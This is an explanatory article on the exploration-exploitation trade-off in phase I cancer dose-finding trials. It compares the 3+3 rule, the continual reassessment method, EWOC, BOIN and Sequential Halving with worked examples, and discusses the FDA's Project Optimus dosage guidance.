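# Treating trial participants versus finding the best dose: the exploration-exploitation trade-off in patient allocation

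## The two aims of a dose-finding trial, stated as a bandit problem

A dose-finding trial is an early clinical trial in which doctors give different amounts of the same drug to different patients, to learn which amount later patients should get. In cancer trials the participants are ill, and the dose they get is also their treatment. The designers therefore aim both to treat the participants well and to find the right dose. Often the same choice serves both aims. But sometimes the dose that looks best for the next patient is one that doctors have already given many times, and giving it again would teach them little about the doses just above and below it.

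Statisticians model choices of this kind as a multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and learns about a machine only by playing it. Playing a machine to learn about it is exploration, and playing the one that currently looks best is exploitation. In a dose-finding trial, the doses are the machines, or arms.

### Trial phases and the two ways a dose can harm

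Villar and Jacko, in *Bandit Procedures for Designing Patient-Centric Clinical Trials*, describe the usual sequence of trials for testing a new drug in people. Phase I establishes whether people can tolerate the drug. Phase II studies how well it works, and what side effects it has, at different doses. Phase III compares it with a placebo or with standard care, and phase IV follows its risks and benefits after approval. Getting a drug from discovery to patients may take 10 to 15 years, and a wrong dose chosen in phase I can be carried into the later trials.

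Phase I trials of most drugs enrol healthy volunteers. Many cancer drugs are too toxic for that, so investigators enrol cancer patients, usually people whose disease has stopped responding to standard treatment. Such patients are rare, which keeps the trials small. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology* describes a typical phase I cancer trial as having some tens of patients, no comparison group and no blinding.

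The main outcome investigators record is whether each patient has a serious toxic reaction. Before the trial starts, they list the reactions that count, usually those of grade 3 or higher on the US National Cancer Institute's scale for side effects. Traditionally, they watch for these reactions during the first cycle of treatment.

An overdose harms participants, and so does an ineffective dose, though toxicity data don't show the harm of an ineffective one. Most participants in phase I cancer trials join in the hope of medical benefit, but the common designs start at a low dose and raise it cautiously. *Reprioritizing Risk and Benefit* points out that some participants will therefore probably get no benefit, even if the drug turns out to work at the right dose. For a person with advanced cancer and no standard treatment left, weeks on a dose too weak to act on the tumour are a real loss.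 A design that protected participants only against toxicity would keep everyone on the lowest dose, which would be too weak to help most of them.

### The maximum tolerated dose and the optimal dose

Call the chance that a given dose causes serious toxicity its toxicity probability, and write *p_k* for the toxicity probability of dose number *k*. Nobody knows these numbers at the start. Before the trial the investigators choose a target toxicity, written *θ*, which is the level of risk they will accept for this disease. Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019), in *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, give the typical range as 0.20 to 0.35. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the dose whose toxicity probability is closest to the target:

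*k\** = the *k* that makes |*θ* − *p_k*| smallest.

A target of 0.30 means accepting that about three patients in ten will have a serious reaction. The reasoning comes from conventional chemotherapy, which kills cells directly. Doctors assume that both its toxicity and its effect on the tumour rise with the dose. If so, the most effective acceptable dose is the highest dose with acceptable toxicity, and investigators can find it by counting toxic reactions, without measuring efficacy.

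This assumption can fail for newer drugs that act on a particular molecular target. Once a drug has saturated the receptors it binds to, a larger dose adds toxicity but no benefit. Aziz and colleagues simulate a drug of this type with six doses. The toxicity probabilities are 0.01, 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60, and the response probabilities are 0.10, 0.35, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60. With a target toxicity of 0.35, the MTD is dose 5, because 0.45 is closer to the target than 0.20 is. But dose 3 is just as likely to produce a response, with a third of the toxicity probability.

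For such drugs the right goal is the optimal dose. Among the doses whose toxicity probability does not exceed the target, this is the lowest one that reaches the highest efficacy. In the example it is dose 3. Aziz and colleagues call it the minimal effective dose. A trial that looks for it has to record both efficacy and toxicity, and trials that do so are called phase I/II trials. The US Food and Drug Administration's Project Optimus aims to reform how developers choose cancer doses now that more of the drugs are targeted ones, according to *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty in Phase I-II* (2025).

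Many clinicians define the MTD as the highest dose with acceptable toxicity. In this example, with 0.35 as the limit, that would be dose 4, not dose 5. Most of the statistical literature instead defines it as the dose whose toxicity is closest to the target, so the MTD can have toxicity somewhat above the target.

### The bandit model

The simplest bandit has two arms. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, imagined a player with two coins of unknown bias who gets a dollar for every head. A player who ignores the results, by alternating the coins or sticking to one picked at random, can earn as much as 50 cents a toss less than someone who knows which coin is better. A player who keeps a coin after heads and switches after tails falls short by at most about 17 cents a toss in the long run. Bandit theorists call the total shortfall over all the tosses the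 regret.

Robbins pointed out that the player in his problem doesn't have to decide, after the last toss, which coin was better. A dose-finding trial, by contrast, is run in order to recommend a dose at the end.

The version for doses goes as follows. There are *K* doses, usually between 3 and 10, which physicians have chosen from earlier experiments. Patients arrive one at a time, *n* of them in all. Each patient gets one dose, and the investigators then see a binary outcome: 1 if the patient has a serious toxic reaction, 0 if not. A 1 occurs with probability *p_k* for a patient on dose *k*, independently of what happened to anyone else. Two rules make up the design:

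- The allocation rule picks the next patient's dose from the results so far.
- The recommendation rule names the dose to carry forward when the trial ends.

The rule for allocating doses to patients can differ from the rule for recommending a dose at the end of the trial. A greedy design, which always gives the next patient the dose that looks best on current data, can recommend the dose it would have given to patient *n* + 1. A design that picks doses partly at random should not do that, because its next dose might be exploratory. It can instead recommend the dose whose observed toxicity rate is closest to the target, or the dose that most patients received.

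The basic bandit model simplifies dose-finding in at least two ways. It assumes that each result is known before the next choice, but toxic reactions take weeks to show, so investigators often treat patients in groups of three and update after each group. It also treats the arms as unrelated, whereas doses come in order. If two patients in three react badly at dose 4, that is evidence against dose 5 as well, even if nobody has taken it. Most practical designs use this ordering.

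A more basic difference between MTD trials and the textbook bandit problem is how they define the best arm. The textbook problem seeks the arm with the largest mean, while an MTD trial seeks a dose somewhere in the middle, where the mean toxicity is closest to *θ*. Choosing the largest mean would select the most toxic dose if investigators scored a toxic reaction as 1, and the weakest dose if they scored the absence of a reaction as 1. As a result, no single patient's outcome works as a reward. For example, a patient who has no reaction on dose 1 would count as a success but may have had no useful treatment.

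So we have to measure how well the trial treats its participants by counting how many get each dose. Let *N_k*(*n*) be the number of the *n* patients who get dose *k*. The regret of an MTD design is the expected number of patients who get a dose other than the MTD, which is *n* minus the expected value of *N_k\**(*n*).

Two further quantities measure how good the final recommendation is. The error probability is the chance that the recommended dose is not the MTD, and it treats all wrong doses alike. Simple regret accounts for how far off the recommendation is. In an MTD trial, it is the expected distance from the target toxicity at the recommended dose, minus the distance at the MTD. If the best available dose has toxicity 0.30, recommending one with toxicity 0.32 counts as a full error in the error probability but adds almost nothing to simple regret. Here and in most of the literature,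 "regret" on its own means the total over the participants.

Investigators can also set the size of the trial in two ways. In the fixed-budget setting, they choose the number of patients *n* in advance and try to minimize the error probability with that many patients. In the fixed-confidence setting, they choose an acceptable error probability, say 10%, and recruit until they can guarantee it, using as few patients as possible. Phase I trials nearly always have a fixed budget, since a hospital needs to know roughly how many patients it must find and pay for.

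### Six doses, 36 patients

Aziz and colleagues simulate another scenario that is easy to work by hand. Six doses have toxicity probabilities of 0.05, 0.12, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50. The target is 0.30 and the trial has 36 patients. The distances from the target are 0.25, 0.18, 0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.20, so dose 4 is the MTD, though the investigators do not know this.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that earlier evidence has ruled out doses 1, 2 and 6, and that two trials test doses 3, 4 and 5.

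In the spreading trial, 12 patients get each dose. The investigators then recommend the dose whose observed toxicity rate is closest to 0.30, breaking ties at random.

In the committing trial, 6 patients get each dose. The investigators then pick the dose whose observed rate is closest to 0.30, breaking ties by the same rule. They give that dose to all 18 remaining patients and recommend it at the end.

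We can use the binomial distribution to calculate how often each trial finds dose 4. After six patients on a dose, the closest possible observed rate to the target is 2/6. Dose 4 produces exactly two reactions in six patients only 32% of the time, while dose 5 does so 28% of the time and dose 3 about 18%, so mistakes are common. Over all combinations of results, the committing trial picks dose 4 with probability 0.42. With 12 patients on each dose, the probability is 0.51. The expected number of people on the MTD in the committing trial is then 6 + 18 × 0.42, or about 13.6.

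| | Committing trial | Spreading trial |
|---|---|---|
| Expected patients on the MTD | 13.6 | 12 |
| Regret (expected patients on another dose) | 22.4 | 24 |
| Error probability | 58% | 49% |
| Simple regret | 0.087 | 0.074 |
| Expected serious toxic reactions | 10.8 | 10.8 |

The committing trial treats one or two more people at the right dose, but it recommends the wrong dose nine percentage points more often. Neither trial performs well, because 36 patients are few and both trials ignore the ordering of the doses, which real designs use.

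The last row shows why the number of toxic reactions does not measure regret. Both trials cause the same expected number, because when the committing trial settles on the wrong dose, that dose is about equally likely to be too low or too high. The extra reactions among patients on too high a dose offset those avoided by patients on dose 3, who are getting a weaker drug.

The committing trial gives the MTD to 13.6 people on average, but the number varies widely. If the early choice was right, 24 people get the MTD, and if it was wrong, which is more common, only 6 do. The spreading trial gives it to 12 people every time. A participant deciding between the two might reasonably care about this variation as well as the average.

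We can't determine by arithmetic whether nine points of reliability are worth more than one or two participants. If thousands of people will later take the drug, the recommendation seems to matter far more. The balance shifts toward the participants when the disease is so rare that most of the people who will ever have it are in the trial.

### Names for the conflict

William R. Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, first stated the problem in 1933, for two rival treatments. He proposed giving each patient a treatment with probability equal to its current chance of being the better one, a rule now known as Thompson sampling. He was concerned for the patients in the study and thought the rule might save many "individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment". Berry (2025) quotes this passage in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* as a forerunner of his own trial designs. In *On the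 Theory of Apportionment*, Thompson (1935) tested the rule with ball bearings in a cut-down cardboard box. When one treatment failed 75% of the time and the other 25%, the worse treatment went to 3 of 100 imaginary patients in one run and 4 in another.

Robbins seems not to have known of this work when he set out his coin problem in 1952. In the same paper he moved from two coins to a treatment that an experimenter can apply at any intensity, and asked how to choose the sequence of intensities to get the largest total response or, "alternatively", to estimate the best intensity. These are the two aims of a dose-finding trial. He then posed a problem in which the response rises with the intensity and the experimenter wants the point where it reaches a given value. This is close to the search for the MTD, though Robbins asked only for a good estimate and attached no penalty to the doses used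 along the way.

The gambling name "two-armed bandit" came later. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces it to a 1956 paper by Bradt and colleagues. He also repeats the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that the problem so wore out Allied analysts during the Second World War that somebody suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

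Writers on trials have since given the conflict several other names. Villar and Jacko speak of learning and earning, where earning means treating patients effectively during the trial. Others write of individual versus collective ethics, meaning what is best for the current patient versus what is best for all future patients. Kim and Gillen (2016) use a variant of that phrase for phase I trials in *A Bayesian adaptive dose-finding algorithm for balancing individual- and population-level ethics*. The label that fits dose finding most closely comes from the title of *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-Finding Studies*, in which Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010) also proved that part of the dilemma is unavoidable.

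The ethical and bandit terms describe much the same problem, but "individual versus collective" suggests that the participants' interests are all on one side, which the bandit terms do not. In the worked example, participants also have an interest in exploration, because 58% of committing trials settle on the wrong dose and give it to 18 participants in a row.

There are four main views on how to weigh the two aims. The first is that every patient should get the dose that looks best on current data, and that this will also lead to a good recommendation. The second is that the final recommendation comes first, and that giving more participants an inferior dose is acceptable if fewer trials then end with the wrong one. The third, a decision-theoretic view that Berry has defended since the 1970s, is that participants and later patients should be counted on one scale. The amount of exploration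 worth doing then depends on the patient horizon, the total number of people the decision will affect. The fourth is a compromise, found in versions of Thompson's rule, in which some exploration continues throughout the trial but only among doses that pass a safety check.

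## Give each patient the dose that now looks best

Outside a trial, a doctor gives a patient the treatment that the evidence favours for that patient. The first of the four views is that a dose-finding trial should work the same way, and that nobody should get a dose that looks worse just because later patients might benefit from the result.

The statistician John O'Quigley has argued since 1990 that each patient should receive the dose that currently looks best. In *Dose-escalation designs in oncology*, Shu and O'Quigley (2008) wrote that designing a trial to be optimal for "anything other than the best estimated treatment for the next patient", or the next group of patients, "is not acceptable".

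The statisticians Whitehead and Brunier suggested in 1995 that a trial could choose doses to benefit the next patient, to improve accuracy for future patients, or to serve a weighted average of the two. In *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (2010), O'Quigley and Conaway replied that current guidelines forbid any procedure that sacrifices the present patient to future ones. They argued that experimenting on a patient is justified only if "the driving goal is the benefit of that same patient". They saw a case for other aims in animals, or in healthy volunteers who are very unlikely to have severe side effects.

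Current guidelines determine what investigators may do, but critics can still ask whether the guidelines are right, especially if following them makes the final dose recommendation worse. Supporters of greedy designs reply that the recommendation need not get worse, because a well-built one also lets investigators find the right dose quickly.

### The 3+3 rule

The older practice in cancer trials is the 3+3 rule. It needs no statistical model:

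1. Investigators give the lowest dose to three patients and wait for the results.
2. If none of the three has a serious toxic reaction, the next three patients get the next dose up.
3. If one of the three reacts, three more patients get the same dose. If none of these reacts, the investigators go up.
4. If two or more patients on a dose react, the investigators stop going up and treat that dose as too toxic.
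5. They return to the dose below and bring the number of patients there to six. If at most one of the six has reacted, they call that dose the MTD. Otherwise they go down again.

These steps don't use a target toxicity, so investigators who would accept a 35% risk follow the same rule as those who would accept 20%. If a dose has toxicity probability *p*, the chance that they go up from it is (1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵. The first term is the chance of no reactions in three patients, and the second is the chance of one reaction in the first three patients and none in the next three. At *p* = 0.30 this is 49%, so with a target of 0.30 the investigators go up past the right dose about half the time. At *p* = 0.15 it is 81%, so they stop at a dose with half the target toxicity almost one time in five.

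The rule also wastes information, because it bases each decision on at most six patients at one dose and doesn't use results from other doses. In the earlier scenario where dose 4 is the MTD, at least nine people must take weaker doses before anyone gets dose 4.

### The continual reassessment method

In *Continual reassessment method*, O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990) proposed treating patients at the current best estimate of the dose with the target toxicity. They wanted to reconcile dose-finding experiments with "the ethical demands of established medical practice". They thought the shape of the whole dose-toxicity curve was of little interest because investigators need to find only that one dose.

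The method, usually called the CRM, starts with a guess. Before the trial, the investigators write down a prior toxicity probability *α_k* for each dose *k*, rising with the dose. Statisticians call this list the skeleton. A common version of the model then says that the true toxicity probability at dose *k* is

*p_k* = *α_k^a*

where *a* is a single unknown positive number. If *a* = 1, the guesses were right. If *a* is below 1, every dose is more toxic than the investigators guessed, and if it is above 1, every dose is less toxic.

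The investigators express their initial uncertainty about *a* as a prior distribution. After each result they update it by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior density by *α_k^a* for each patient who reacted on dose *k* and by 1 − *α_k^a* for each patient who did not react on dose *k*. They then rescale the product to integrate to 1, which gives the posterior distribution. They take its mean as the estimate of *a*, use it in the formula to estimate each dose's toxicity, and give the next patient the dose whose estimate is closest to the target.

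For example, a trial might have six doses with prior toxicities of 0.04, 0.07, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.70, a target of 0.20, and an exponential prior for *a* with mean 1, whose density is *e^−a*. Dose 3 looks best at the start, so patient 1 gets it. If patient 1 has no toxic reaction, the posterior density is proportional to *e^−a*(1 − 0.20*^a*), and its mean is 1.38. The table shows these steps for three patients.

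| | Estimate of *a* | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 | Dose 6 | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Patient 1, dose 3, no reaction | 1.38 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 4 |
| Patient 2, dose 4, reaction | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 2 |
| Patient 3, dose 2, no reaction | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 3 |

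The trial continues like this until it has enrolled all its patients. Because the method is greedy, the recommended dose is the one the next patient would have received.

### Why the shared curve helps a greedy rule

When patient 2 reacted to dose 4, the estimated toxicity of every dose rose. The estimate for dose 6, which nobody had taken, went from 0.61 to 0.76.

Without this sharing, a greedy rule can do very badly. Suppose the investigators treat the doses as unrelated, and at first consider every toxicity probability from 0 to 1 equally likely for each. An untried dose then has an expected toxicity of 0.50, which is 0.30 away from the target of 0.20. Patient 1 gets dose 1, and neither that patient nor any later one has a toxic reaction. The estimate for dose 1 falls towards zero, but even zero is only 0.20 away from the target. Dose 1 therefore always looks better than an untried dose,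 and everyone gets it, even once it is clearly too weak. Under the CRM, the same results would also lower the estimates for all the higher doses, so the greedy rule would move to a higher dose.

Concentrating patients on one dose also gives a more precise estimate of its toxicity. If the CRM settles on the right dose, in large trials it estimates that dose's toxicity as precisely as if every patient had taken it from the start. For a toxicity of 0.30 and 36 patients, that precision corresponds to a standard error of about 0.08, compared with about 0.13 if only 12 of the 36 had taken the dose.

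The gain depends on the design settling on the right dose. Azriel and colleagues dispute Shu and O'Quigley's requirement because they proved that a design that always gives the estimated MTD can settle on a wrong dose unless strong assumptions about the dose-toxicity curve hold.

### One parameter or two

A curve with one adjustable number is a crude description of a drug. The usual richer choice is the two-parameter logistic model, in which the toxicity probability at dose *k* is

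*e^(b + a·x_k)* / (1 + *e^(b + a·x_k)*).

Here *x_k* is a number standing for the dose, *a* sets how steeply toxicity rises and *b* sets its general level.

O'Quigley and his co-authors object to the richer model because of how the greedy rule allocates patients. Once a greedy design has settled, all new patients get the same dose, so their results can be used to estimate only the toxicity at that dose. Infinitely many combinations of *a* and *b* give the same toxicity there, so the data cannot show which is right. The one-parameter curve may be wrong far from the target, but it only has to be roughly right near it.

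Shu and O'Quigley give an extreme example of the instability. One patient takes the lowest of six doses and has a serious reaction, and the two-parameter method recommends the highest dose for the next patient. They say such behaviour is uncommon. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher had found in simulations that the one-parameter version worked better in trials of up to about 25 patients, even when the two-parameter model had generated the data. Gerke and Siedentop (2008) reached the opposite conclusion, but in all three of their scenarios the target lay exactly halfway between two doses, and they counted only the lower dose as correct.

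The one-parameter model can also go wrong. *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Oron and Hoff, 2012) describes a trial with 15 doses that began at the lowest, although the prior guess for the MTD was dose 10. The first 16 patients had no serious reactions, and the investigators agreed to jump from dose 4 to dose 7. The next two patients both reacted, but the model still recommended going up to dose 9. The investigators stopped and redesigned the trial with a two-parameter model and a decision rule that penalised toxicity more. Because the original model shared information across doses, the 16 good results at low doses had moved its single parameter so far that two bad results at a higher dose could not move it back enough.

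### Safeguards

The table above shows why few investigators would run the method unmodified. The first patient gets the third-lowest dose based on a guess, and the second gets a higher one. If patient 1 had reacted, the estimate of *a* would have dropped to 0.38 and patient 2 would have received dose 1. In 1994, *A comparison of two phase I trial designs* argued that the original method would treat more patients at very high doses than the standard design, and that trials would take longer.

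Most CRM trials now start at or near the lowest dose, and many forbid going up by more than one dose at a time. Two trials at the M.D. Anderson Center in Texas, both published in 2004 with a target reaction rate of 30%, illustrate the danger of skipping doses. In the trial that forbade skipping, 23 of the 27 patients took dose 3 and seven of them had serious reactions, which is almost exactly 30%. The other trial had six doses and allowed skipping. Six patients took dose 3 without a reaction, and the next group went straight to dose 6, where three of four reacted. The investigators then went down to dose 4, where five of six reacted, and back to dose 3, where three of six did. Half of the 22 patients had a serious reaction. The first trial also had fewer doses and a steeper skeleton, so the difference in results isn't entirely due to skipping, but allowing it clearly made the jump from dose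 3 to dose 6 possible.

Another common change is to treat patients in groups of three. Piantadosi, Fisher and Grossman did this to reduce calculation and make the estimates more stable for a group of hospitals testing brain tumour drugs (*Practical implementation of a modified continual reassessment method for dose-finding trials*).

O'Quigley and Conaway retell a 16-patient example that uses several of these safeguards. The skeleton and target are those in the table, and dose 2 has a true toxicity of 0.22, which makes it the MTD. The first three patients take dose 1 and the next three take dose 2, and none react. Two of the next three patients react to dose 3. The investigators start using the model only after these reactions. They fit it by maximum likelihood instead of using a prior, choosing the value of *a* that makes the observed results most probable. This requires at least one patient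 with a reaction and one without.

The estimate of *a* is 0.715, which gives a toxicity of 0.15 at dose 2 and 0.32 at dose 3, so patient 10 gets dose 2. That patient does not react, *a* rises to 0.759, and dose 2 remains the closest to the target. All the remaining patients get it too. The final toxicity estimate for dose 2 is 0.212, very near the true value, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.39. The 3+3 rule would also have given patient 10 dose 2, but would have stopped after three more patients if at most one of them reacted.

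Some two-stage designs get through the weak early doses faster by treating a single patient at each dose while side effects stay mild. The investigators grade severity from 0 to 4, slow down when someone has a moderate reaction, and start using the model after the first dose-limiting reaction.

### Escalation with overdose control

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998) thought investigators had a stronger ethical duty to keep the chance of an overdose low than to give each patient the dose closest to the MTD. In their method, escalation with overdose control (EWOC), investigators take a low percentile of the posterior distribution of the MTD, often the 25th, rather than a central estimate, and give the dose nearest to it. Using the 25th percentile keeps the chance that the dose is above the MTD to about one in four.

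After patient 3 in the table, the posterior probability that a dose is more toxic than the target is 27% for dose 1, 36% for dose 2 and 66% for dose 3. The CRM would give patient 4 dose 3, because its estimated toxicity of 0.24 is closest to the target of 0.20. EWOC at the 25th percentile would give patient 4 dose 1.

O'Quigley and Conaway see no fundamental difference between the methods, since both estimate the right dose and give it, and EWOC only counts an overdose as worse than an equal underdose. That is true statistically, but the methods' doses for patient 4 are two levels apart. Doing what is best for the next patient therefore requires deciding how much worse an overdose is than a dose too weak to work. People with advanced cancer and no other treatment might well decide this differently from their doctors.

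### Interval designs

Interval designs have a similar aim but don't fit a curve. The best known is the Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN. *Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Kojima, 2022) gives its interval as 0.236 to 0.358 for a target toxicity rate of 0.30. If the observed toxicity rate at the current dose is below the interval, the next group goes up one dose. If it is above, the group goes down one, and otherwise it stays. With three patients on a dose, the next group goes up after no toxic reactions, stays after one, and goes down after two or three.

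The cut-offs come from comparing the target, 0.30, with two alternatives, by default 0.6 and 1.4 times the target, or 0.18 and 0.42 here. An observed rate of 23.6% fits true toxicity rates of 0.18 and 0.30 equally well. Below that rate, 0.18 fits better, so the investigators raise the dose. The upper cut-off works the same way with 0.30 and 0.42.

For safety, the investigators also drop a dose and every higher one if the posterior probability that the dose is more toxic than the target exceeds 95%. Starting from a uniform prior, three reactions in three patients give a probability of 99%, so the investigators drop the dose. Two in three give 92%, so the next patients get a lower dose, but later patients could receive the original dose again.

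The keyboard design is similar. It divides the range of possible toxicity rates into intervals 0.10 wide, called keys, with one centred on the target rate. Investigators raise, lower or keep the dose depending on which key most probably contains the current dose's toxicity rate.

Oron and Flournoy (2024), in *Up-and-Down*, group BOIN with the CRM as "Aim-for-Target" designs. But BOIN is not strictly greedy, because investigators look only at the current dose when they choose the next one. Kojima built a greedy version that compares the estimated toxicity of every dose tried so far. The main attraction of the original BOIN is convenience, because a hospital can print all the decisions on one page before the trial starts.

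### What investigators use

The 3+3 rule is still the most common design in published phase I cancer trials. About 74% of those published from 2020 to 2022 used it, down from 88% in an earlier survey. The CRM and BOIN were the main alternatives. Model-based designs made up only 1.6% of phase I cancer trials between 1991 and 2006.

Subbiah's *Impact of FDA Project Optimus Guidance on Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials* summarises a study of 367 newer phase I cancer trials, from 2021 to 2024, in which the share with Bayesian designs rose from 48% to 75%. According to Targeted Oncology's *A Review of Early Phase Trial Design*, the trials came from one American network, Sarah Cannon, so the share elsewhere may be lower. Published trials also lag behind current practice, because investigators choose a design years before the results appear.

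Real trials give some support to the claim that the CRM treats its participants well. Iasonos and O'Quigley reviewed 53 CRM trials published between 2003 and 2013. Cytel's *Bayesian Trial Designs are Safe, Efficient & Flexible* reports that in these trials, on average, 18% of patients had dose-limiting reactions and 74% took the MTD or a dose near it.

The first figure is reassuring about safety, but the second is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody knows the true MTD in a real trial, so the reviewers could only compare each patient's dose with the dose the trial recommended. A greedy design recommends the dose it settles on, and most of its patients will have received that dose or one near it, whether or not it was the true MTD.

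## Put finding the right dose first

A phase I trial treats a few dozen people, but thousands may later take the dose it recommends. Some statisticians and regulators give this imbalance the most weight, so they accept that more participants will get an inferior dose if that makes the final recommendation more reliable.

In the 36-patient example, the trial that spread its patients evenly over three doses found the right dose 51% of the time. The trial that committed early found it 42% of the time, though it treated an average of 1.6 more patients at that dose. If 10,000 later patients take whatever dose the trial recommends, the even split would put an average of 900 more of them on the right dose.

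This calculation assumes that nobody corrects a wrong dose later. Phase II and III trials could do so, but the economist Charles Manski (2023), in *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*, points out that phase III trials rarely compare doses. Investigators usually compare one dose of the new drug, often the MTD in cancer trials, with an established therapy or a placebo. If the new drug does better, it can go on sale at that dose, and nobody learns whether half as much would have worked as well.

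### Comparing doses before approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now recommends that companies compare doses of a cancer drug before they apply for its approval. It launched Project Optimus in 2021, published draft guidance in January 2023, and issued the final version, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products*, in 2024.

The FDA accepts that looking for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) suited conventional chemotherapy. With targeted drugs, investigators in some trials never reach an MTD, and patients may take the drugs for months or years. Over that time, persistent mild diarrhoea can make someone stop taking a drug that was working, and investigators who count only severe reactions will miss it.

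In the earlier example of a drug with an efficacy plateau, dose 3 worked as well as dose 5, the MTD, but had a toxicity probability of 0.15 instead of 0.45. If 1,000 later patients took dose 5 instead of dose 3, about 300 more would have a serious reaction, with no extra benefit.

The FDA gives two reasons for settling the dose before approval. If companies wait, large numbers of patients may take a dose that they tolerate poorly or that doesn't give the full benefit. Trials that compare doses can also be hard to complete once the drug is on the market.

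It recommends a randomised, parallel dose-response trial. Investigators pick two or more doses that still look reasonable after the first dose-finding trial and assign patients to them at random, most simply in equal numbers. Randomising makes the groups comparable, whereas in an escalating trial the patients on high doses joined later than those on low doses and may differ from them in other ways. Investigators may also hide which dose each patient is getting, because people may expect more from a higher dose, and may close a group early if interim results are bad.

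The trial doesn't need enough patients to prove that one dose is better than another, which is a large concession. With 40 patients each on doses 3 and 5 of the plateau drug, we would expect 6 serious reactions on dose 3 and 18 on dose 5, a clear difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference in response rates would extend about 21 percentage points either way, so the trial could easily miss a drop in the response rate from 60% to 50% at the lower dose. An 80% chance of detecting that drop would require nearly 400 patients on each dose. A trial of modest size can therefore show that a lower dose is safer much more readily than it can show that the lower dose is just as effective.

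The advice does not bind companies, but the FDA can put a trial on hold if the sponsor has not justified its doses. The agency also says that being in one of its faster-approval programmes does not excuse a sponsor from this work. It still listed the 2024 document as final in February 2026. Its related draft on early trials of drugs for solid tumours, *Early-Phase IND Protocol Recommendations for Solid Tumors* (2026), is open for comment until 11 January 2027.

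### Melanoma doses that models call into question

Immunotherapy for melanoma shows what can happen without such comparisons. These drugs stimulate the immune system to attack the cancer, but it may also attack healthy tissue, sometimes fatally. Manski cites three phase III trials, published between 2015 and 2018, in patients whose melanoma could be surgically removed. None provides direct evidence on whether other doses might work better. Mathematical models by Ratain and Goldstein (2018) and by Peer and colleagues (2022) suggest that doctors could cut the doses used in these trials by at least 50% without losing efficacy.

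A model that predicts the effect of an untested dose can be wrong. The melanoma results are a good reason to run a randomised comparison of the doses, but they are not enough on their own to justify halving the dose.

Mark Ratain, who directs the Center for Personalized Therapeutics at University of Chicago Medicine, blames the regulators. In Precision Oncology News' *FDA Guiding Industry to Optimize Cancer Drug Dosing in Precision Oncology Era*, he says they "basically gave oncology a pass" because they wanted new drugs quickly and mistakenly believed that more drug was better. The agency can also require a company to study the dose after approval. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2024) presents this as second best to doing the work earlier.

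Manski wants more trials of dosage too, but he thinks the FDA has not made clear what those trials should aim to find. In its draft, the agency defined the optimal dosage as one that can maximise the balance of benefit and risk, or provide the desired effect "while minimizing toxicity". The final version keeps almost the same words. If benefit and toxicity both keep rising with the dose, no dose gives both the most benefit and the least toxicity, so someone must decide how much toxicity a given benefit is worth. Manski would combine the two in a single measure of patient health. His objection is weaker for a drug whose benefit truly plateaus, because the lowest dose on the plateau is as effective as the higher ones and less toxic.

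For such a drug, randomising patients to improve the dose recommendation may also benefit them. In the two-dose trial above, half the patients get dose 3 and avoid much of the toxicity, whereas a greedy design aimed at the MTD would tend to move them towards dose 5.

### Sequential Halving

The bandit version of this view is best-arm identification. The investigators have a fixed number of patients and aim only to minimize the chance that their final recommendation is wrong. A standard algorithm is Sequential Halving, which Karnin and colleagues published in 2013. Aziz and colleagues adapted it to the search for the MTD.

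The algorithm has log₂ *K* phases, rounded up to a whole number, where *K* is the number of doses. Each phase uses an equal share of the patients and works as follows:

1. Investigators split the phase's patients equally among the doses still in the running.
2. For each dose, they calculate the share of this phase's patients who had a serious toxic reaction.
3. They drop the half of the doses whose rates are furthest from the target, and go on to the next phase.

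They recommend the last dose left. With six doses, log₂ 6 is 2.58, so there are three phases. A trial of 36 patients then looks like this:

| Phase | Doses still in | Patients per dose | Patients in the phase | Doses kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 1 |

The first phase is the weak point at this size. In the earlier scenario, the toxicity probabilities are 0.05, 0.12, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50 and the target is 0.30, so dose 4 is the MTD. With two patients on a dose, the observed rate can only be 0, 50% or 100%. Dose 4 produces no reactions in two patients 49% of the time, and the investigators then can't tell it from the weaker doses. Over all possible results, with ties broken at random, they have a 43% chance of dropping dose 4 after the first phase.

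Sequential Halving is designed only to get the recommendation right, but in this scenario it has just a 27% chance, approximately, of recommending dose 4. In simulations of the same scenario by Aziz and colleagues, the 3+3 rule found dose 4 in 29% of trials and the CRM, a greedy design, in 54%. Unlike the CRM, Sequential Halving ignores the ordering of the doses.

### What the error bound guarantees

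Aziz and colleagues prove that the error probability of Sequential Halving is at most

9 log₂(*K*) × exp(−*n* / (8 *H*₂ log₂ *K*)),

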